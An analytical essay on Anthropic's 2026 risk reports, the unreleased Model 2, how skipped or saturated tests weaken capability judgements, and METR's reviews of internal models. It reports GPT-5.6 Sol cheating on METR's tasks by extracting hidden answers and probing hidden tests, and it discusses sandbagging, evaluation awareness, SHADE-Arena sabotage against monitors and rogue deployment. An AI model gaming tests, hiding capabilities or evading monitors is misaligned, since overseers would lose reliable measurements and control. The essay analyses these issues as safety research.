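Some press coverage turned Anthropic's lower confidence into a statement about Model 2. Axios introduced the sentence "we are less confident in this assessment than we were in prior risk reports" with the words "Regarding Model 2", so a reader could easily conclude that Anthropic was unsure of its assessment because it had not fully tested the model. SiliconANGLE connects the same sentence to the threshold for automated research, and Benzinga and the cybersecurity blog post also link the lower confidence to the automated-research rating. The rest of the sentence supports the automated-research reading, because the stated reason is that the tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". That reason concerns tests Anthropic had run, and it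 would also apply to Mythos 5, which had been through the full assessment.

The two problems also have different remedies. Anthropic could fill in Model 2's missing results by running tests it already has. Fixing saturation requires harder tests, and running the old ones on Model 2 would have done little to restore confidence in the automated-research rating. CoBench partly addresses saturation, and Model 2 does have a score on it.

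Anthropic counts a model's tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions as a catastrophic risk, as the LessWrong post makes clear. SiliconANGLE's article instead lists it under "smaller hazards", separate from catastrophic risks such as biological weapons. Someone who read only that article might think that the rating Anthropic had just raised concerned something minor.

The other rating that got worse was for known chemical and biological weapons, and the change had nothing to do with Model 2. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers meant to block dangerous biology requests did not run on contractors' conversations with its models, about 133 million chats. When Anthropic discovered this, it revised its February rating from "very low" to "low". The Next Web considers this the report's most serious finding and notes that most coverage led with misalignment. Far more people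 than a developer's employees may be using its models before any customer does, which would weaken the argument that weapons tests matter less for internal models because a company has few employees.

### Exploratory model or dangerous model

Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains and does not intend to release. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, instead states that the company would not release Model 2 "due to increased concerns over AI misalignment and cybersecurity risks".

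The OECD entry is weak evidence because its summary is labelled as AI-generated, the page carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views, and it cites the same Risk Report as the other sources. Anthropic announced on the same day that it had a stronger model, that it would not release it, and that its estimate of misalignment risk had gone up. It gave separate reasons for withholding the model and for raising the estimate, and the higher risk was not its stated reason for withholding the model.

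thezvi, who read much more of the report than its summary, treats the question as open. Model 2 might be too specialised for internal work to make a good product. It might be too dangerous, or Anthropic might fear that releasing it would help competitors move faster. He also points to the relatively low adoption of Fable 5 as a reason to hold such a model back. He offers these as plausible reasons and doesn't claim that Anthropic gave any of them.

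Anthropic's later releases count against the idea that it withheld Model 2 because of cybersecurity. Within weeks it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which it said had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released. Both matched or exceeded Mythos 5 in Anthropic's internal evaluations. Anthropic heavily filtered Fable and restricted Mythos, and it could have tried the same approach with Model 2 if cybersecurity had been the only obstacle.

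Axios reports that Anthropic was not slowing its development more generally, and contrasts this with OpenAI's slower release of Astra. An analyst quoted by Axios found this encouraging rather than alarming, arguing that Anthropic would probably reach human-level AI first because it was not pausing internally while others slowed down.

The documents therefore support Anthropic's account better than the OECD's, with some reservations. The statement to Axios came from the company, and outsiders have no records from the start of Model 2's training that would show what Anthropic then intended. The report's wording is also a little weaker than the statement, because having no current plans to release a model doesn't rule out earlier or later plans. The word "exploratory" describes why Anthropic trained the model but doesn't show how much the company came to depend on it.

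The missing tests are a reason to doubt that Anthropic judged Model 2 too dangerous to release. OpenAI had found specific faults in GPT-6.1 Astra before cancelling it. Anthropic published no comparable finding about Model 2 and had not completed the assessment that would normally produce one.

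## How a missing test weakens a judgement about capability

Anthropic lost confidence in its August 2026 rating for automated research but did not change the rating. The rating is an estimate of how large the risk is, and confidence in it depends on the evidence behind it. A practical way to gauge that confidence is to ask how much one good new result would change the estimate.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 2% chance that its model exceeds some capability threshold. If it based that estimate on a dozen demanding tests, one more result will hardly change it. But if it simply assumed that the new model resembles the last one, a single bad result could multiply the estimate several times, so the developer has more reason to keep testing and to leave a margin in its safeguards.

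### What a test does to the odds

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the correct way to revise a belief in the light of evidence. It is easiest to use with odds. A chance of 5% corresponds to odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. For a model that may be above or below a threshold, the rule is:

odds after the result = odds before the result × (chance of the result if the model is above ÷ chance of the result if the model is below)

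Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. If a result is equally likely in both cases, the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change.

This example uses invented numbers. Before testing, a developer estimates a 5% chance that a model exceeds a threshold, which is odds of 1/19. Its test flags 80% of models above the threshold and wrongly flags 10% of those below, so a model above the threshold has a 20% chance of passing and a model below it has a 90% chance. If the model passes, the odds that it exceeds the threshold become 1/19 × 0.20/0.90, a chance of about 1.2%. If the test flags it, the odds become 1/19 × 0.80/0.10, a chance of about 30%.

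If the developer skips the test, the chance stays at 5%. It also stays at 5% if the test is saturated and can no longer tell the two groups apart. For example, if the test flags 95% of models on both sides of the threshold, the likelihood ratio is 1 whatever the result, and any score the developer publishes is no evidence of which side the model is on. A test that still separates the groups a little would change the chance only slightly.

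Skipping a test does not in itself raise the estimated risk, but it removes information that would help separate dangerous models from safe ones. Among 1,000 models like the one in the example, 50 would be above the threshold. The test would flag 40 of them, along with 95 that are below it. The developer could then look more closely at those 135 models, though it would miss ten dangerous ones. Without the test, it would have to either miss all 50 or treat all 1,000 as dangerous.

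A developer's reason for skipping a test can also be evidence about the model's capability, though outsiders usually can't check it. If outsiders know that the developer avoided the test because it expected a worrying result, they should raise their estimate of the model's capability. If the developer skipped the test because it had no plans to release the model, as seems likely with Model 2, outsiders learn little about the model from the omission.

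Without a test, people who started from different estimates also have no test result to bring them closer together. Suppose an outside critic starts at 20%. If the model passes the test, the developer's estimate falls to 1.2% and the critic's to 5.3%. If nobody runs the test, they remain 15 points apart and can only argue about their starting assumptions.

Further tests help most when their errors have different causes. If the model passes a second test of the same quality, the chance falls to about 0.3%, provided the two tests' errors are independent. But if the testers use the same poor instructions in both, a dangerous model can pass twice for the same reason, and the second pass adds little evidence.

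### What fifty clean trials rule out

In many alignment and safeguard tests, testers run a model repeatedly and count how often it misbehaves. Even if they see no failures in n independent trials, they can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/n, a statistical rule of thumb called the rule of three. After 50 clean trials, the rate could still be about 6%.

The rule comes from the chance of n clean trials in a row, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if the true failure rate is p. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 50 trials the exact answer is 5.8%. If staff ran a model with that failure rate 10,000 times a day, it could misbehave nearly 600 times a day and still have had a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 50 trials.

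The bound holds only for situations like those in the test, and only if the trials are independent. Fifty variations on one prompt count as fewer than fifty independent trials. Without any trials, the rule gives no bound.

### Four causes of weak evidence

A developer's evidence can be weak because the developer skipped a test, used a saturated one, or elicited the model's abilities poorly, or because the model recognised the test. The table extends the invented example, again starting from a 5% chance that the model is above the threshold.

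| Situation | Flags among models above | Flags among models below | Chance of being above after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound test | 80% | 10% | 1.2% |
| Omitted test | none | none | 5% (no result) |
| Saturated test | 95% | 95% | 5% |
| Poor elicitation | 30% | 5% | 3.7% |
| Strong models recognise the test and hold back | 5% | 10% | 5.3% |

An omitted test is the least misleading of these problems if the developer discloses it, because readers then know that nobody measured the capability. Saturation is most serious when a developer wants to show that a model can't do something, because a near-perfect score can't support that conclusion.

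A poorly elicited test is more misleading than a skipped test because its result looks reassuring. In the table, a developer that mistakes a poorly elicited test for a sound one will report a risk of 1.2% when the evidence supports 3.7%.

An experiment in Anthropic's *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows how much the set-up can matter. In SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated work environments, testers give a model an ordinary task and a harmful side task. A monitor, in this case Claude Sonnet 3.7, scores how suspicious the model's conduct is from 0 to 100. The model succeeds if it completes the side task with a score below 30, a cut-off that Anthropic chose to keep false alarms under 1%.

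Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4's ability to carry out sabotage in three set-ups. The model succeeded in 0% of attempts when the monitor could read its extended reasoning, in 17% when extended reasoning was off, and in 26% when it also had a hidden scratchpad for private notes. Its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7, scored 11%, 11% and 16%. Someone who had seen only the results with readable reasoning would have concluded that the newer model was worse at sabotage, but it scored higher than Sonnet 3.7 in the other two set-ups. Opus 4 did badly with readable reasoning because it kept mentioning the side task in that reasoning, even when instructed not to.

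Some of these differences come from the test conditions rather than measurement error. A monitor can't read what a model writes in a private scratchpad, and Anthropic notes that the scratchpad makes the task artificially easy. Anthropic considered every score low enough to support its conclusion, but it lacked high confidence in its elicitation. It had tried better prompts and some small-scale fine-tuning (brief additional training), and thought that more work on the prompts could noticeably improve the results.

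Tests of an internal model should include more expensive set-ups than customers would use. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR found it plausible that the model could reliably do hour-long software tasks with very expensive support, such as a system that takes a vote among 1,000 attempts. METR did not think this made the model dangerous, partly because of the cost, but a developer has the computing power to run its own model this way.

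If the more capable models are also the ones that recognise a test and hold back, a pass can even be slight evidence that a model is more capable, as in the last row of the table. More trials of the same kind give a more precise estimate of how the model behaves in tests, but leave its behaviour at work as uncertain as before.

Anthropic and METR disagreed about how serious this problem was for Opus 4. Anthropic argued that the model would have to think through a deception in writing, where monitors would probably notice it. METR replied that recognising an evaluation might be simple enough that the model could learn to do it without written reasoning. Anthropic also thought that pretending to be weak would serve few of a scheming model's goals, because staff would then give it less work and fewer powers. METR countered that such a model might want to mislead researchers about the trend in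 capabilities while it waited for a better opportunity. METR still considered such deception unlikely in a model as limited as Opus 4, but that reassurance weakens as models improve.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Several of these problems arose together in June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's new flagship. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Sol frequently cheated on METR's software tasks. In one, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests that would decide its score. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent set-up.

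The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the tasks' reliable range |

The usual method put Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The 270-hour figure is nearly seven working weeks. The interval for discarded attempts runs from less than two working days to more than five working years.

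None of the three treatments is clearly right. A model that cheats might also have been able to solve the task properly, so counting every cheating attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting them as successes credits the model with weeks of software work when it may only have found a leaked answer, though finding the leak also takes skill. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

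METR considered none of the figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reached a compatible conclusion, placing the model below the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement.

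METR's conclusion is reasonable, but the horizon tests did little to support it. An evaluator that had run no tests of its own could have made much the same argument from the trend and the developer's benchmarks. Such an argument works well while progress is steady, but it would probably miss a sudden jump, which is what a test is most needed to detect.

METR also found substantial awareness of the test environment in Sol's reasoning. The model's obvious misconduct somewhat reassured METR, because a developer that catches cheating and clumsy concealment would probably catch worse things too. METR could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, since those models might have learned to evade detection. A clean record is likely whether a model behaves well or hides its faults well, so evaluators cannot tell which from the record alone. METR argues that they would need deep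 access to a company's internal systems to find out.

### Inference from a similar, fully tested model

When a developer skips a full assessment of a new model, it usually relies on the test results of an earlier one. The developer argues that the new model was trained similarly and is only a little stronger, so the old conclusions should still hold. In Bayesian terms, the earlier results serve as the starting estimate for the new model.

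The strength of this argument depends on how much more capable the new model is than the tested one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the tested model has a 1.2% chance of being above the threshold. If there is a 1% chance that the improvements since then carried the new model across, its total chance is about 2.2%. If that chance is 10%, the total is about 11%, and the earlier model's good result is nearly irrelevant. The tested model's distance from the threshold also matters, because a small gain could carry the new model across if the tested model fell just short, but not if it fell far short.

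In its pilot report, Anthropic set out conditions for this kind of inference. The report dealt with sabotage, meaning misaligned actions by the model itself that contribute to a later catastrophe, and concluded that the risk from Opus 4 was very low but not negligible. To let later models inherit this conclusion, Anthropic listed the claims on which it rested, with an example of what would cast doubt on each. The conditions that bear most directly on similarity are these:

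- Anthropic has run an alignment audit on any new model in wide use, whether inside or outside the company.
- The new model's reasoning has not improved on that of Opus 4 by as much as three months of progress at the early-2025 rate.
- A competitive new model does not do dramatically more of its reasoning outside text that people can read.
- The new model has had less than five times as much reinforcement learning as the previous covered model, and its initial training has not brought gains worth a fivefold increase in computing power.
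- The model does not score far below what its scale and training would lead one to expect, which could be a sign of sandbagging.

Other conditions concern how the model is deployed. For example, a deployment would cast doubt on the report if fewer than 25 technical staff had a meaningful view of the model's behaviour, or if the model carried out a critical safety function almost alone, without experts regularly reviewing its work in depth.

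The audit condition is the most important one for internal models. Even when all the other conditions were met, Anthropic did not let similarity replace testing entirely. For a model built from the same base with similar methods, it said a smaller set of tests might suffice: the automated audit, a blackmail scenario, a review of training data and SHADE-Arena. It exempted only small "patch" training runs that used less than 5% of the original fine-tuning compute and that it did not expect to change the model's conduct. It also accepted small-scale use before the assessment was complete, provided people directly supervised any action with real-world effects. Anthropic was this cautious because it considered alignment very sensitive to the details of fine-tuning.

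Claude Opus 4.1 met the conditions. Anthropic had built it to behave much like Opus 4, expected only a moderate gain in agentic work, and ran a lightweight audit that turned up no major new concerns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not meet the conditions, although Anthropic had released both before it finished the report in October 2025. Sonnet 4.5 had additional capabilities, and both models were more aware of being evaluated. Anthropic excluded Haiku 4.5 without citing any gain in capability, so a model can fall outside the scope of an earlier safety argument just because the tests behind that argument work less well on it.

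METR agreed that the sabotage risk from Opus 4 was very low, that Opus 4.1 was within scope, and that the risk should also be low for other models that met the conditions. But its agreement about Opus 4.1 relied on information that Anthropic had removed from the public report. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective compute had grown between models. Outsiders who have only the public report know even less, and cannot tell how close a new model is to the fivefold limit.

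The review also exposed a problem with relying on the developer's own account of its training. METR had asked whether training might have taught the model to keep incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning. Anthropic first answered that any training pressure to do this was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The mistake was honest, but without a reviewer it might have gone into the safety argument for the next model.

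The inference is strongest for a model like Opus 4.1, which was trained similarly to Opus 4 and was only moderately better. Anthropic argued persuasively that for Opus 4 to be feigning unreliability, models would have had to go quickly from being truly unreliable to being both reliable and skilled at hiding it. Such a jump is less likely when a new model is only a small step beyond a well-understood one.

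The inference is weaker when a model's gains are uneven. Model 2's small lead over Mythos 5 on the general index would fit comfortably within a three-month limit, but its lead on CoBench appears larger. A developer that judged similarity by the index alone could miss a large gain in the ability that matters most for automated research. It should compare the models on each danger separately and run the full test for any danger where the gain is large.

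New training methods also weaken the judgement. A developer that moves to a different kind of reinforcement learning, or lets a model reason in a form that people can't read, may produce a model that scores similarly to its predecessor but behaves differently. The old results then come from a model that worked differently. Benchmarks of general ability would not reveal the change, which is why Anthropic's conditions include the training method as well as the size of the capability gain.

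Small steps can also add up. If the first tested ancestor has a 1.2% chance of being over the threshold, and each of five successive models has a 2% chance of crossing it, the chance for the fifth successor is almost 11%, even though nobody would have seen a large jump. Anthropic's fivefold limit is open to this problem because Anthropic measures it from the previous covered model. Two successive fourfold increases would each stay within the limit but together amount to sixteenfold. The three-month limit protects better because Anthropic measures it from Opus 4 itself. Developers that argue from similarity should therefore always compare the new model with the last one they tested fully.

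The judgement also depends on how well people know the earlier model. When Anthropic assessed Opus 4, it could draw on wide public use of Sonnet 3.7. Its own researchers and many independent ones had also spent at least several person-years looking for misaligned objectives in Sonnet 3.7. Independent researchers cannot study an unreleased model in this way. If a company builds several internal models in a row and tests each one lightly, its assessment of every new model relies on a less familiar predecessor.

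### Experience from internal use

A developer may have few test results for an internal model but thousands of hours of experience using it. For some questions, this experience is better evidence than tests. Employees bring real problems, work on them for days, and want the model to succeed, so they try hard to elicit its abilities. Their successes establish a minimum for what the model can do, but their failures are weaker evidence of its limits because they may not have tried the right approach.

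Anthropic's monitoring of Opus 4 gives a sense of how much a developer can learn about a model's conduct from using it internally. Staff ran about 15,000 Claude Code sessions in the first week of internal deployment. Sonnet 3.7 reviewed more than 95% of them, and a researcher then read the 50 or so that looked most suspicious. Across its internal monitoring, Anthropic reported no action that would significantly weaken its security or be a meaningful step towards copies of the model running without authorisation (a "rogue deployment").

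The rule of three gives a rough upper limit on the rate of serious misconduct consistent with such a result. If the monitor had been perfect, about 14,250 clean sessions would put the rate below about one in 4,750. In early tests with staged misconduct, however, it caught 50% of subtle attacks and 70% of simpler ones, at a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. If it also caught half of the real cases, the limit would double to about one in 2,400, which would allow six serious incidents a week at that level of use. This calculation assumes that sessions are independent and that the researcher would have recognised any misconduct among the 50.

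That is much stronger evidence than 50 clean trials in a laboratory. It helps rule out habits, such as regularly sabotaging experiments, but does little to rule out a single damaging act. Anthropic similarly found less reassurance against harm from one-off actions than against plans that require long, reliable and hidden work. The evidence also arrives only after staff have begun taking the risk, so a company can use it to justify wider access but not initial access.

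In 2025, Anthropic also argued that its earlier models had not changed their behaviour in major ways between internal testing, internal use and public release. If so, experience from one stage would be a good guide to the next. The later case of Mythos Preview is a reason for caution, because the one-day review missed its most concerning behaviour, which then appeared during internal use.

For automated research, internal use is probably the most informative evidence a company can get, because staff give the model the same kind of work that the company is trying to judge. But the company has to measure the effect by recording which tasks the model finished, how much help it needed and how long people would have taken, since impressions are a poor replacement for these records. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research, which drew part of its evidence from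 a staff survey, and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

Internal use provides very little evidence about whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. Engineers who write software with a model have no reason to ask it how to make a pathogen more dangerous, and a responsible company would not want them to try casually. Even a million coding sessions would therefore include almost no tests of this ability. A model's record in other fields is not a substitute, because a model can be above the threshold in one field and below it in another. For example, OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in both cybersecurity and biology but below High in self-improvement.

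The pilot report does not help here either, because Anthropic excluded dangers in which deliberate misuse by people plays a central role. To learn whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, specialists have to question it with its safeguards off, under secure conditions. A developer that skips those tests can rely only on results from an earlier model, and it will not learn from everyday use whether new training has made those results out of date.

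## What outside reviewers found about unreleased models

The evaluator METR examined AI companies' internal models, or the companies' claims about them, several times in 2026. Sometimes it could question the models directly, and in other cases it worked from internal records and interviews, or only from a finished document. The companies also had a say in what METR could publish, so readers can check some of its findings much better than others.

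### Agents inside four companies

In February 2026, METR began a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to find out whether AI agents working inside these companies might intentionally cause harm there. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, covers 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models at the time, including their raw chains of thought (the unedited text a model writes while working through a problem).

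According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies also shared nonpublic information, such as how they used the models internally. METR studied the agents' capabilities, their alignment and how the companies monitored them. It thought the agents might well have been capable of setting up a very small "rogue deployment", in which some of them would keep working on their own unnoticed by staff, and might also have had a reason to try. METR was judging what the agents might have managed, and even a few agents running unnoticed for a short time could count. Still, METR had been partly reassured in 2025 by Claude Opus 4's limited capabilities, and by the following spring it could rely much less on such limits.

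METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then approve which nonpublic evidence went into the public version, according to a METR thread reproduced in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

Of METR's examinations in 2026, this one gives the best evidence about how internal models behave, because METR could use the models itself and compare four developers. But the findings cover only one month, and Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, four months after that period ended.

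### The February report on automated research

In the same month, METR published a review of the section on risks from automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. METR thought that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion there.

Anthropic had surveyed its staff about their use of its models, but METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the sample size, the coarseness of the questions and how Anthropic had framed them. It had also found in earlier research that it is hard to get accurate answers to such surveys.

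METR also found that Anthropic, in its main argument, had overlooked the possibility that AI could accelerate research substantially before fully automating it. Even if no model can replace a company's researchers, its research may be moving twice as fast because each researcher completes far more experiments. Anthropic's threshold concerns the pace of progress, so evidence that the company still needs its researchers does not settle whether it has reached that threshold.

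METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists materials it received beyond the published text, including a draft of an internal review of the report and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions, but much of the evidence was nonpublic anyway, including Anthropic's internal research tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration. Readers could therefore follow METR's criticism of the reasoning but could not look up the underlying results.

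METR criticized Anthropic's argument, and the conclusion could still be true despite its poor support. But the poor support does mean that Anthropic's confidence in February came from something other than the evidence it had presented.

### Two reviews of the August report

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, with very different levels of access. Its October review of the misalignment section was light and relied only on the document. A reviewer with only the document can find faulty reasoning or dangers the company has overlooked, but has to accept the company's facts, which may be wrong. In the earlier review of Opus 4, Anthropic corrected its account of the model's training only after METR asked for details, and nothing in the original text would have revealed the mistake.

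METR received a private version of the Risk Report and extensive internal data for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thinks it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold by then.

The private version helps to explain the second finding. In the public version, Anthropic said only that the speed-up from AI was still less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one indicator in the private version pointed to a factor of 1.97, and thought Anthropic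 would have informed readers better by describing the result as roughly two.

METR's suggestion is fair. Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Anthropic's public wording accurately described its central estimate, but someone who read only that wording could reasonably have imagined a figure of 1.3 or 1.5 and concluded that the threshold was not close. Anthropic left out of the public version information that could have corrected that impression.

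METR's two findings are compatible because Anthropic designed the threshold as an early warning, which should come while the danger is still small. For the same reason, METR's agreement that risk was low does not support Anthropic's claim that it was below the threshold. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by the time Anthropic reaches the threshold, it plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) If Anthropic is late to recognise that it has crossed the threshold, these protections may also be late.

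### How fast Anthropic's models were improving

METR reviewed the August section as part of a larger study of whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

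METR's team held about 15 interviews and saw internal models' benchmark scores, with sample tasks. It also had records of training compute, efficiency gains, headcount and code output, along with Anthropic's surveys and analyses. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models for this study, so it relied on Anthropic's measurements of them.

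METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. That range reflects METR's overall judgement. In a narrower calculation using the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

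The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from METR's choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty varies across tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

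Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate also falls to 1.4 if the calculation includes models from all developers. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The first reason would weaken the main finding, because a low starting point makes the later rise look steeper. METR also acknowledged that Anthropic may have had a slow period before late 2025.

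METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration came from AI.

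The staff polls were again weak evidence, and METR gave them very little weight. In informal votes on the company's Slack, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. They answered with little thought, and a gain in one person's productivity is different from a gain in the company's progress. For example, a researcher who can set up an experiment 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run.

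METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, according to thezvi, which makes it less likely that they read their expectations into ambiguous data. But METR's members did not all agree on the doubling, and the index mostly reflects tasks with answers that are easy to check. Research also involves choosing what to try next, and a model could improve quickly on checkable tasks without getting much better at choosing what to try.

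### What the unreleased models added

The newer internal models are evidence against the idea that Anthropic made one large jump with Mythos and otherwise progressed at its old pace.

Suppose a company's index had been rising by 15 points a year, and six months later its best model is 15 points higher instead of 7.5. That result fits equally well with a doubled pace and with a single leap of 7.5 points on top of the old pace. After another six months, the company will be 30 points above its starting point if it has doubled its pace, but only 22.5 if it made a single leap. Distinguishing the two explanations therefore requires results from the newest models, which a company is most likely to have kept internal.

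To include unreleased models, METR needed a date for each, but these models have no release date. One useful substitute is the day most Anthropic employees gained access. This puts released and unreleased models on the same timeline and gives outsiders an idea of how long a model had been in use before they heard of it.

The results for the internal models could also reflect a mixture of the two explanations. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, redraws METR's chart in several ways. A substantial jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the data quite well. The analysis is informal and relies only on the public chart. But if it is right, Anthropic's continuing pace is noticeably less than double the earlier one, because part of the gain since October 2025 was a one-time jump.

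On the same chart, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 each scored 1.6 to 1.7 points above a public model with the same date, which is about three weeks of progress at the recent rate of about 29 points a year. Public models were therefore not far behind in general ability at those dates. However, the CoBench results for Model 2 suggest that the index may understate how useful the internal models were for research.

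### What the redactions hid

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information, and METR says Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on them. It could also freely state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

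The redactions make some conclusions much harder to check than others. The index scores are public, so outsiders can redraw the chart and argue about the slope. They cannot properly check the claim that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, such as shortages of data or of computing power for experiments, so readers have to take METR's conclusion about them on trust. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this assessment, and its understanding had changed several times as it received more detail.

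METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to put it together. The hidden evidence therefore does not necessarily make a stronger case, although thezvi takes METR to be implying that it does. Publishing everything might have started an argument without settling it, but outsiders could have taken part.

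Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on grounds of commercial secrecy and safety. METR recorded the company's reasons without endorsing them.

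### Models 3 and 4 and the Mythos 5.2 system card

Anthropic finished training Model 3 between August and September 2026 and Model 4 between September and October, according to The Indian Express. Mythos 5.2 is a variant of Model 3, while Model 4 remained internal. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 includes index results for an unnamed "internal model", which Zvi Mowshowitz says is presumably Model 4.

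METR did test the early version of Model 3, in work separate from its study of acceleration. It considered the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research at Anthropic, but was not certain. Part of the evidence came from Anthropic, which reported that the model solved "a clear majority" of a set of unpublished research tasks, each representing about a month of academic work. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, suspects that METR could run few tests of its own.

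In the system card, Anthropic's estimate of its pace is almost identical to METR's. The table lists these figures with the other recent estimates. The lower bound for Opus 5.5 comes from thezvi's account of that model's system card.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5 |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 system card | 1.88 (95% interval 1.62 to 2.28) |
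| METR, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR, from one indicator in the private August report | 1.97 |

Anthropic previously described a one-time jump in capability, but it states in the Mythos 5.2 card that a change of slope now describes the trend better. This agrees with what METR found when it added the internal models.

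Despite the close agreement on the numbers, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not met its threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Mowshowitz objects that the company cannot rule out a doubling when its own interval extends to 2.28. Anthropic refitted the trend 100 times to see how much the result varied, and 32 of the refits gave a factor of two or more. He is right that substantial doubt remains, though on these figures alone a pace below two is more likely.

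The wording of the threshold adds further difficulties. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) sets out its two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the doubling must plausibly be due to AI automating research rather than to more compute or other inputs. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted report. Based on the public version, she thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

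The first condition may be harder to meet than METR's estimate suggests. METR measured the increase from Anthropic's average pace between March 2024 and October 2025, but the policy's baseline is the *fastest* sustained rate before AI mattered. If Anthropic was unusually slow in those months, doubling that pace would not meet the condition.

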